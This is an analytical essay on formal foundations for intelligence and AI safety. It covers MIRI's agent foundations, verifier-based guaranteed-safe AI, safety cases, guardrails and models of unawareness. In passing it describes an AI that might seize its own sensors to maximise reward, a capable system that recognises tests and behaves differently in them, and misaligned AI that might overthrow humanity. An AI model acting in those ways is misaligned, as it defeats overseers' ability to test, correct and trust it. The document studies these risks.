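Tomaso Poggio argues for general laws of intelligence on the grounds that we can now compare two working kinds, one produced by evolution and the other by engineers. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) place AI somewhere between 1800, when Alessandro Volta built the first battery, and 1864, when Maxwell had a theory of electromagnetism. They conclude that the two kinds of intelligence probably have shared or closely connected principles, and they propose two candidate principles.

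Sparse compositionality means that the functions worth learning are built from small parts, each with only a few inputs. A table of every result of a function of eight quantities, each with ten possible values, has 100 million entries. If the function combines the quantities in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, and so on, it consists of seven small functions with 100 entries each, or 700 in all. A learner that knows how the parts connect has only those 700 entries to learn. Poggio and Gabrieli point out that any function a computer can calculate efficiently provably has this kind of structure. They use this structure to explain why networks need many layers.

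Genericity is meant to explain why simple training methods find such structures. According to this principle, the functions people care about give early, partial signals of where the solution lies, so a learner can improve step by step. Poggio and Gabrieli admit that the principle is more conjectural.

Valiant's enzyme example shows why the second principle is needed. If the cell should make the enzyme only when chemicals 3, 7 and 12 are all present, each chemical gives a partial signal. Making the enzyme is right a quarter of the time when chemical 3 is present, and never when it is absent. A rule that the cell should make the enzyme only when an odd number of the three are present is just as compositional, since it takes only two small steps to compute. But knowing whether one or even two of the chemicals are present doesn't help predict the answer. Evolution cannot reach this rule efficiently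 in Valiant's model, and gradient descent has similar trouble with long rules of this kind.

The two principles therefore connect evolution with deep learning in a way that has some mathematical content. But the argument from two examples is weaker than it looks because the examples are not independent. Engineers took the idea of neural networks from brains, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so what the two intelligences share could come partly from this borrowing.

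Comparing birds with aeroplanes is fairer than comparing two unrelated inventions, since engineers studied birds too. Both depend on the same laws of lift, but those laws describe the air and do not explain feathers. Sparse compositionality is likewise a claim about the world that minds have to learn about. If true, it helps explain how a learner copes with new arrangements of familiar parts, but not how it copes with new kinds of parts, which Kauffman and his colleagues say evolution keeps producing.

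### Explaining intelligence and building it

Ngo worried that a theory could be true and still useless to engineers. He noted that the mathematics of evolution is sound but does not help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy thought the example was misleading because an engineer improving a bird would be altering an existing, messy design. Someone building something like a bird from scratch would need a theory of machines that maintain and copy themselves, just as car makers need mechanics and thermodynamics.

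Attempts to build AIXI test this. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published an approximation that learned several small games from experience, including tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man. To make it run, they gave up the set of all programs, which was meant to cover the unforeseen, and used a much smaller family of models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, but the company built its Atari player on Bellman's equation and a deep network.

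Kosoy expects a theory of intelligence to help engineers in the way that complexity theory helps programmers. If a programmer learns that a problem takes exponential time in general, she can stop looking for a fast method that always works and concentrate on small or special cases. Poggio's principles could help in the same way if engineers could use them to predict, before training a network, which tasks it would fail to learn. So far the principles mostly explain designs that already worked. Engineers used convolutional networks for decades before anyone attributed their success to sparse compositionality.

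A theory of intelligence therefore may not help anyone build it. It also would not refute Lehman and colleagues, because their doubts are about formal problem statements, and a law that fits both evolution and deep learning would be a formal description.

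## The case that safety needs formal foundations

A theory of intelligence might help people control an intelligent machine even if it doesn't help them build one. Some researchers who accept much of what Lehman and colleagues say about evolution's achievements therefore draw a different lesson from them. Evolution shows that a process with no understanding of its task can produce intelligence, but they argue that this gives no assurance about what that intelligence will do.

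### Capability without aim

In an interview with Petillo, Kosoy calls evolution a primitive, brute-force algorithm that eventually created a much more sophisticated one, the human brain. She draws on an idea from Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, that capability has a "basin of attraction" and alignment does not. An aligned system pursues the goals people want it to pursue. In an open world, predicting events and making plans helps almost any creature, whatever it wants, so very different searches can all produce capable agents. Nothing similar pulls those searches towards friendship, beauty or the other things people value. Kosoy attributes these human values to accidents of evolution on one planet.

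Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrast them with traditional handcrafted software. Engineers write the training program, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the network. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares predicting a system's behaviour from those numbers to predicting a person's behaviour from a long string of DNA, and says AI engineers know even less than geneticists do.

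The book also uses evolution to warn about training. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them more immediate desires, such as a taste for sweet food, rather than a wish to leave as many descendants as possible. Sweetness used to be a good sign of energy, but people now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which provides almost none. They also use contraception.

Suppose fruit and honey are the only sweet foods in a region, and also its richest sources of energy. A creature that prefers sweetness and one that prefers energy will make the same choices at every meal, so selection cannot favour either. They will behave differently only when someone invents a calorie-free sweetener. Training that depends only on a system's behaviour has the same limitation, because two different goals can produce the same behaviour on every training example.

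Critics think evolution is a poor model of AI development. Steven Byrnes argues that people will probably write the learning algorithm themselves rather than use a blind search to find it. Quintin Pope argues that learning during a single life is a better comparison. Evolution could shape a person's values only indirectly, through genes that build a learning brain, whereas developers adjust the network itself and can correct it as it learns. These are good reasons not to predict how AI will turn out from the history of contraception. But the problem of the two creatures remains, because developers can add a sweetener to the training examples only after thinking of it.

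A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The case for formal foundations requires only that some failures would be too severe to learn from and that testing might not reveal them in advance, which is a weaker claim than the one in the book's title.

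### Why MIRI wanted the theory first

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's research programme. It begins with an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have allowed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein infer that good behaviour in tests is not enough when a system may find strategies its programmers never imagined.

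They grant that application has often preceded theory, a point LeCun would later make about the steam engine. But they claim that certain theoretical insights must come first where mistakes can kill people. Engineers would need to understand exactly what problem a system is meant to solve, and why that system should be expected to solve it. Engineers can't gain the second kind of understanding until the system exists, but theorists can work on the first in advance.

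MIRI wanted to give general intelligence a formal foundation like the one computer chess has. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to follow every line of play to its end and work backwards to find the best move. No computer can do this for the whole game, but the description explains what practical chess programs approximate.

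In a 2018 dialogue, Yudkowsky imagined a world that has aircraft but lacks Newton's laws and calculus. Its engineers assume that a rocket will reach the Moon if they point it at the Moon and let the pilot steer. But during a three-day flight, the Moon moves about 265,000 kilometres, or 76 times its own diameter. Aiming at where the Moon will be also fails, because gravity bends the rocket's path. The mathematicians in the dialogue are trying to work out how fast a cannonball must travel to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth without landing. By Newton's laws, the answer is about 7.9 kilometres per second. They study this problem because it is simpler than a real flight, and they think that people who cannot solve it have little chance of solving the real one.

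The earlier essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* uses the same analogy and proposes a comparably simple goal for AI, which is to produce as much diamond as possible. If researchers could program a computer to do this reliably, a large share of the work on alignment would be complete. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a problem with even this goal. A programmer can define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, but the machine may model the world in terms of quantum physics, where nothing is labelled "atom". An agent that scores well on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence would not help, because it maximises a reward it observes and might do so by seizing control of its own sensors.

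Another of MIRI's problems concerned programs that design their successors. Suppose a program will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor is more intelligent, so the program cannot predict its individual actions. It has to reason instead that the successor acts only after proving an action safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent logical system of the usual strength can prove "if this statement is provable here, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The program can therefore approve a successor only if the successor uses a weaker logic, so each generation would have to use a weaker logic than the one before.

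Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI made progress on a related problem in 2016. They described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved and comes to trust its own future judgments in a precise sense. The reasoner is computable but far too slow to use.

The rocket analogy assumes that intelligence has something like Newton's laws to discover, which Ngo doubted. It also leaves out the reason for urgency, since real rocket engineers learned much from rockets that blew up. In a review of the 2025 book, Adler offers a better comparison on this point. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions before a spacecraft enters the planet's atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander appears to have crashed because its engineers did not anticipate something. Yudkowsky and Soares think controlling a superintelligence would be harder, because engineers at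 least have precise methods for navigating to an unfamiliar planet.

One reader argued in a discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda* that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive working prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The agenda's history gives this some support, since MIRI chose its problems before large language models existed and little of its theory has connected with those models.

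### Out of time

MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and shifted to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that this later effort had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) announced in a strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought the whole field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Most of its researchers had answered a poll in late 2023 on when AI would reach general human ability, and their median estimate was nine years away.

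The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. In December MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now wanted governments to suspend the development of frontier AI.

This was a judgment about speed. MIRI did not conclude that safety could do without theory, and it wanted a halt partly because no one had the necessary understanding. But the decision also counts against the programme, because a method that cannot finish in time makes no one safer. A commenter on the strategy update thought MIRI had given up too soon, and estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking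 for the ether before Einstein made it unnecessary, and their progress must have looked hopeless from outside too.

Kosoy also disagreed with MIRI. She told Petillo that halting AI development only gains time, which would be best spent on theory. She thought dangerous AI was probably still several decades away, so her plan is much less attractive to anyone who accepts MIRI's shorter estimate.

Kosoy's main argument for theory is that a steady trend in today's systems can break when conditions change. For example, no one could tell from the temperature readings of water warmed from 20 to 90 degrees that it is about to boil. Someone who understands why a trend holds has a chance of predicting where it will stop. She adds that imitating people cannot keep AI within familiar conditions forever, because a system able to defend the world against dangerous AI would have to plan far beyond anything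 in its training data.

Kosoy does not expect every useful result to be a complete proof. Cryptographers rely on unproven conjectures that have withstood many attempts to refute them, such as the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. A safety argument could rest on conjectures that have survived similar scrutiny. Theorists might also explain deep learning well enough to prove things about it, design new algorithms that they understand from the start, or study simple algorithms that resemble the practical ones. Kosoy wants experiments as well, but she thinks alignment research currently lacks theory.

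### A model, a specification and a verifier

A newer proposal is to seek formal guarantees without waiting for a complete theory of agents. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a family of approaches that share three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

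Suppose the delivery robot has to drive 50 squares beside a canal. It falls in only if its wheels slip sideways three times in a row, because it returns to its lane after any step without a slip. The world model gives each step a 1 per cent chance of a slip, independent of the others. The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in per trip. The probability of three slips in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, and such a run could begin on at most 50 steps. The verifier can therefore prove that the chance of falling in is no more than 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000, so the robot passes.

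The robot's controller can be a neural network that no one understands, as long as the verifier can prove that the robot always steers back to its lane. Similarly, in mathematics, a language model can find a proof informally and Lean can check it. The formal mechanism is in the verifier, so the network can be as messy as evolution's products.

If the path ices over, the first slip still has a 1 per cent chance, but each slip makes another one 90 per cent likely. A run of three slips then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.0081, and the bound for the trip rises to about 40 per cent. The original proof is still valid, but it applies only when slips are independent, just as the thermostat's proof applies only when the window is shut.

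Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate some of this, and want world models to represent Knightian uncertainty as well as ordinary probabilities. The engineers could say only that the chance of a second slip is between 1 and 90 per cent, and have the verifier assume the worst. It would then reject the robot unless the robot kept further from the water. This gives real protection even if no one knows how often the path freezes. But it also makes the verifier more cautious, because each possibility the engineers add to the model can only weaken the bound. If the model allowed everything, the verifier could prove almost nothing.

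Writing the specification is also difficult. "Do not enter the canal" is easy to formalise, but "do no harm" is not. The first practical uses are therefore likely to be narrow. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the approach through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. ARIA considered applications such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models and agree on what counts as a failure.

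Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and co-author of the 2024 proposal, has suggested another design. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are. It could act as a guardrail for a more ordinary agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

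How the guardrail combines its theories matters a great deal. Suppose it has three theories about an action and blocks anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| B | 9 per cent | 2 per cent |
| C | 1 per cent | 60 per cent |

The average chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 60, or about 0.87 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. In a 2024 paper on the mathematics of such guardrails, Bengio and colleagues studied a more cautious rule, which uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. It would block the action because of theory C. This rule would protect an agent from some of the surprises that AIXI would fail to avoid, such as the questioner with the gun, as long as the dangerous theory was probable enough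 to count. But their guarantees assume realizability, which means that the true theory is among those the guardrail considers.

### Where verified systems fail

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof concerns symbols, and no one can prove that the symbols match the physical world. Advocates of verification had suggested DNA synthesis machines that would provably never produce anything dangerous. Dickson replies that proving this would require a model of what any piece of DNA might do inside a human body, and biologists are nowhere near having such a model.

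Ordinary software provides some evidence about how much formal foundations matter. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that a program that generated random tests for compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a proof of correctness for most of its parts, and the few bugs they found in it were in parts the proof did not cover. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified systems for coordinating networked computers and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the surrounding software, errors in specifications, and faults in the verification tools.

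Both sides can use these results. Verification practically eliminated the errors it addressed, which years of testing had failed to do for other compilers. The remaining failures came from people's assumptions. Compilers are also a favourable case because a programming language, unlike a street, has a written definition. An AI system that acts in an open world would require far more assumptions, which would have to cover the unknown unknowns that Lehman and colleagues describe. They object that robust reinforcement learning still needs someone to specify what may change and by how much, and the same objection applies to a world model.

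Defenders can reply that a conditional guarantee is better than none. It eliminates the failures that people have foreseen and gives them a written list of assumptions to examine. Engineers can also have a system monitor some of these assumptions while it runs. If the robot's world model is right, it should almost never slip three times in a row, so it could stop and call for help after two slips, even if it knows nothing about ice. But stopping has to be safe, which it isn't on a railway crossing, and the first sign that a model is wrong may be an accident.

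### Evidence without proof

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants also rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapt the idea to advanced AI. A developer might argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Each claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence such as tests, monitoring records or, where available, proofs.

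Such a case can cover things no one can formalise. For example, an evaluator can test whether a model can help amateurs make a weapon by having amateurs try, without defining "help" mathematically. Critics can also challenge every step of the case, but they have to judge whether the steps support the conclusion, whereas a computer can check a proof.

Statistics limits what tests can show. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 successful deliveries, the robot's failure rate is probably under 1 in 1,000. Ricky Butler and George Finelli pointed out in 1993 that this makes very high reliability practically impossible to demonstrate by testing. To demonstrate a rate below one failure in a billion hours, a common standard for the worst failures in aviation, testers would need 3 billion hours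 without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. A capable AI system might recognise a test and behave differently in it, and even many tests run last summer would not cover a street market that opens in the autumn. Safety cases based on outside controls aim to address the first problem by having a team try to defeat the controls. For the second, Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, suggests using open-ended search to generate many different test scenarios. Earlier researchers had evolved images that looked nothing like familiar objects but that a neural network confidently misclassified. Lehman's search would use evolution's creativity to find failures in a similar way, though only among the scenarios that the simulator can produce.

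Safety cases and formal guarantees are therefore less opposed than their advocates sometimes suggest. Both depend on assumptions about the world, and a safety case can include a proof. The disagreement is over what to do when no one can prove the important claim. A developer with a safety case can proceed on strong evidence, but Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the developer should not proceed where one failure could be final.

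### Creativity and control

Open-ended systems are harder for either approach, because their purpose is to produce things their designers did not expect. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman asked whether anyone can control the creativity of such systems predictably without losing what makes them useful. There is little reason to run an open-ended search if the designer permits only outputs that are easy to foresee, but without any limits the designer cannot say in advance what it might produce.

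Lehman's 2019 chapter explains why researchers in his field had seldom met the problem. Their simulated worlds usually contained only what the task required, such as walls and a light switch, so there was no vase for a robot to break on its way to the switch. Anyone who moves such a system into an office has to decide what it must not damage, and a complete list is unrealistic.

One compromise is to let the search run freely in a closed setting and check each product before releasing it. This works well if people can specify what they want. An open-ended search for faster sorting programs could try any program, however strange, because a verifier can prove that a finished program sorts correctly. This approach works less well for a new medicine or a new kind of AI agent, whose effects depend on the world outside. Zhang and colleagues ran their self-modifying coding agents in isolated environments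 with time limits, and recorded which agent had produced which. These precautions restrict where an agent can act and help people trace a bad change, but they do not establish that an agent would be safe outside those environments.

In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argue that the problem grows as a system runs, because a safeguard designed for its early outputs may not suit later ones. They want oversight that adapts with the system. Hughes and colleagues' requirement that outputs stay learnable to human observers would help with oversight, but an output that people understand, such as a new weapon, can still be harmful.

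Evolution has produced some ways to limit harm. Lehman mentions cooperation between species, and the combination of curiosity and fear that lets a young animal explore without taking every risk. But these evolved through the deaths of a great many animals, and diversify-and-filter cannot protect against a failure that leaves no survivors to select from.

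## Whether the unforeseen can be given a formal model

A formal guarantee protects people only while its assumptions hold, so it matters whether a model can allow for events its makers have not thought of. Lehman and colleagues doubt that the usual extensions of the MDP can do this, because someone still has to specify in advance what may change. But statisticians, economists and computer scientists have found ways to model ignorance, some of them decades before the problem arose in machine learning. Their models do not need a full list of what may happen, though each needs something else in its place.

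### A probability for "something else"

Bayesians reply to Knight that a reasoner can give some probability to "something I have not thought of". If the delivery robot finds a road blocked, it might give 0.70 to a parked lorry, 0.25 to roadworks and 0.05 to any other cause. On this view, Knightian uncertainty is the ordinary uncertainty of reasoners who have limited time and imagination and have learned that they overlook things.

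Such a reasoner can also express how shaky a probability is. Someone may give a probability of 0.5 both to heads on the next toss of a coin and to her town banning delivery robots within 20 years. She expects the first figure to stay at 0.5 until the toss, but she expects the second to move a long way, perhaps to 0.1 or 0.9, because things will happen that she cannot now imagine. She can't predict which way it will move, because if she could, she should already have changed it. Expecting a large change still gives her a reason to look for information and put off irreversible decisions, which is much of what believers in Knightian uncertainty recommend.

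The reply works less well once evidence arrives. Suppose the robot hears music from behind the obstacle, which has a probability of 0.01 if the cause is a lorry or roadworks. Bayes' rule also requires the probability of music if the cause is something the robot has not thought of. If that is also 0.01, the probability of "something else" stays at 5 per cent. If it is 0.2, the probability of "something else" rises to 0.05 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2), or about 51 per cent. No one can say which figure is right without some idea of what that cause might be.

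Data can sometimes show how much probability to set aside for kinds of thing not yet seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If N observations include n₁ kinds of thing that appeared exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about n₁/N. For example, if a naturalist has caught 100 insects and 12 species turned up only once, the naturalist should put the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species at about 0.12. This works because if the naturalist removed one of the 100 insects at random, the chance that none of the other 99 shared its species would be exactly 0.12. The next catch is nearly the same situation, with 100 insects to compare against instead of 99.

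The idea extends to longer periods. Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Another two years of trapping should yield 118 − 74 + 44 − … new species, or about 75, according to a formula that Good and G. H. Toulmin published in 1956. The number of undiscovered species can therefore be estimated without discovering any of them, although the odds of inventing the wheel can't be estimated without inventing it.

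The naturalist cannot use the estimate to decide whether to sleep under a net, because it does not indicate whether the next new insect will be a harmless beetle or a mosquito that carries malaria. The estimate also assumes that the observations come independently from an unchanging source. If a robot has met 10,000 obstacles, including five kinds that it met only once, the formula gives a chance of 0.0005 that the next will be of a new kind. That figure would be no help on the first day of a new street market, when the mix of obstacles would change. Someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as a kind. A naturalist who divided the same insects into more species would probably find more that appeared only once, and so would estimate a higher chance that the next insect will be of a new species.

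### Ranges of probability and the worst case

Another approach is to stop representing uncertainty with a single probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls, the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both preferences. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red seems to think that fewer than half the balls in the second are red, but her preference when betting on black implies that fewer than half are black.

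Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler modelled such preferences mathematically in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if she had a set of probabilities and judged each option by its lowest expected value over that set. One of the axioms is a preference for hedging. For example, a person who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has exactly an even chance of winning with the second urn, whatever is in it.

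Suppose a cautious person can have $4 for certain, or a ticket that pays $10 with a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. The ticket's expected value lies between $2 and $7, and she takes the $4 because she judges the ticket by the lower figure. A Bayesian who considered every probability in the range equally likely would use the average, 0.45, value the ticket at $4.50 and choose it. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 0.44 and 0.46, the average would be the same, but the cautious person would now value the ticket at $4.40 and choose it too. Knight thought the quality of the evidence should affect choices in this way, but Friedman's theory does not allow it.

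She can also escape Ramsey's argument about betting. She would buy the ticket for less than $2 or issue one for more than $7, and would do neither at prices in between, so a bookmaker cannot trap her into a certain loss with a pair of bets on the same event.

The rule depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the range began at 0 instead of 0.2, the ticket would be worth nothing to her. If she allowed every probability from 0 to 1 for every event, any action that could conceivably kill her would look as bad as certain death, and she would have no reason to prefer crossing the road at a green light to crossing at a red one. Someone therefore has to set limits narrow enough to be useful and wide enough to include the true probability. Someone also has to know the possible results in advance. The calculation assumes that the ticket pays either $10 or nothing, so it leaves out the possibility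 that the ticket is forged and gets her arrested.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel have adapted sets of probabilities to learning, in a theory they call infra-Bayesianism. It is meant to work without the realizability assumption. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that a Bayesian learner can use only hypotheses simple enough for it to compute with, and is therefore completely certain that the world is that simple. (AIXI considers every computable world, but no one can run it.)

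In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless series of binary digits. Suppose every second digit is 0 and the others follow no pattern the learner could compute. Each Bayesian hypothesis has to predict all the digits, so each is wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions in which every second digit is 0, with no restriction on the rest. The learner has a prior over many such sets, and if the world lies inside one of them, the learner can discover this and use it.

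The delivery robot might consider the hypothesis that the canal path is clear before eight in the morning, whatever happens elsewhere in the town. This hypothesis is consistent with street markets, trams and machines that no one has yet invented, without describing any of them. The robot's engineers would still have to find a regularity that holds, but they would not have to model the rest of the town.

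Sets of probabilities create a difficulty when evidence arrives, because updating each distribution in the set separately can overturn a sensible plan. Another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, shows this. Bet A wins on red or yellow, and bet B wins on black or yellow. A cautious person chooses B, because it wins with 60 of the 90 balls, while A may win with only 30. Someone then draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. B now wins only if the ball is black, and there may be no black balls. A wins if the ball is red, which has a chance of at least one in three. The cautious person would therefore switch to A, even though yellow would have won either bet and she could have foreseen changing her mind.

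Infra-Bayesianism avoids this reversal by tracking what each option would have earned if events had gone differently. If the urn has no black balls, it has 60 yellow ones, and B would have won with all of them. When she counts the yellow balls, B still wins with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the urn contains, so she keeps it.

### The first infra-Bayesian program

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first program to implement the theory, which had gone several years without an implementation. The researchers tested the program mainly on "bandits", tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers that pay out at different rates. When they gave it only ordinary probabilities, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

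In another test, one lever gave 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step for unknown and perhaps hostile reasons, so past results could not be used to predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second lever, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 points per step. Its regret, the reward lost compared with the best choice, was at most 0.3 per step, when the first lever's probability was 0.7 and the second's was 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favoured the first lever could have a regret of 0.5 per step. However, Aryal and colleagues had given their Bayesian agents priors that put all the probability on one corner of the allowed range, and they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread the probability evenly would also have chosen the second lever.

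Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice. The agent can take two boxes or only the closed one. The open box holds $1. The closed box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the closed box is the better policy when the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the infra-Bayesian agent did so in those cases. Kosoy considers such problems a special case of non-realizability, because an agent can't contain a complete model of something that is modelling it. But this agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the test didn't expose it to anything unforeseen.

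The most informative test used traps. One lever gave 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 lever also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The reported regrets correspond to a 1 per cent chance of that loss per pull and 100 pulls per run. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and prepared for whichever type of world was worse.

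| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A badly mistaken prior was disastrous for the greedy Bayesian agent, and using Thompson sampling instead hardly helped. The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior. But in safe worlds it earned 0.4 points less on nearly every pull because it avoided the better lever.

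The Bayesian agent could have avoided the disaster without an accurate prior. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 points means an average loss of 10 points per pull, while the better lever's advantage is 0.4 points. Once an agent knows which lever pays more, it will therefore avoid that lever if it puts the chance of a risky world above 4 per cent. The agent failed because its prior was 1 per cent when the true figure was 99 per cent, and a designer who was unsure would be unlikely to choose that prior.

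The designers had also foreseen the traps. They had described both the safe and the risky world to every agent, and the infra-Bayesian agent lacked only the probability of each. This is a known unknown with no probability, like Keynes's European war. The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and tasks with no changing state, and its regret can still grow in proportion to the number of steps. Aryal and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It shows that the mathematics can run on a computer, but has not yet tested the theory's main promise, that an agent can learn something useful about a world no hypothesis fully describes.

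### Unawareness in economics

A shopkeeper in 2018 who had insured her shop against fire and flood might never have thought of a pandemic. Economists call this unawareness, and it differs from her uncertainty about whether the shop would catch fire. Their usual models begin with a state space, a list of all the ways the world might be. In these models, a person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible.

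Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that such models leave no room for the shopkeeper's condition. They started from three plausible requirements:

- Someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it will happen, and does not know that she doesn't know.
- No one can know that she is unaware of a particular event. (If the shopkeeper could think "I am unaware of pandemics", she would be aware of them.)
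- Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models add that people know whatever is true in every state. Now suppose that the shopkeeper is unaware of pandemics. She is then unaware of her own unawareness, so she does not know that she doesn't know about it. But no one can ever know of such unawareness, so "she does not know that she is unaware of pandemics" is true in every state. The standard model therefore implies that she knows this statement, which is a contradiction. In symbols, with U for "is unaware of", K for "knows", ¬ for "not" and ⊆ for "is contained in":

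U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(every state) = no state

Nobody in the model can be unaware of anything. If a modeller drops the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, but still assumes that they know the consequences of what they know, then anyone unaware of one thing knows nothing at all.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) denies that the theorem establishes what its title claims. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary state spaces can represent two of them, but perhaps not the third. Both sides want a mathematical model of unawareness but disagree about which properties it has.

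Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2005), in *Interactive Unawareness*, satisfied the requirements by using several state spaces, each with its own vocabulary, instead of one. If fire and pandemics are the only questions, there are four spaces: one whose states settle both questions, one for fire alone, one for pandemics alone and one for neither. The actual world is a state in the richest space, but the shopkeeper considers only states in the space for fire. Statements about pandemics are neither true nor false there, so "she does not know that she is unaware of pandemics" is no longer true in every state, and the proof fails.

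The model can also include an insurer who has thought of pandemics and knows that the shopkeeper has not. The insurer might exclude them in the small print, and economists can work out what happens when people with different vocabularies make contracts. But the economist has to put pandemics into the richest space before the model can represent the shopkeeper as unaware of them. Economists can therefore use the model to describe formally what someone else has overlooked, but not what they have overlooked themselves.

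In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø used axioms about choice to derive a rule for what a person should believe after discovering something new. New possibilities lower the probabilities of the old ones but keep them in the same proportions. Suppose the robot gave 0.6 to a clear road, 0.3 to a parked lorry and 0.1 to roadworks before it learned that there are street markets. If it gives markets 0.2, the other figures fall to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, and a clear road is still twice as likely as a lorry. Ruling the market out again would restore the original numbers, which explains the name. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot add the market in the first place, because it never raises a probability from zero.

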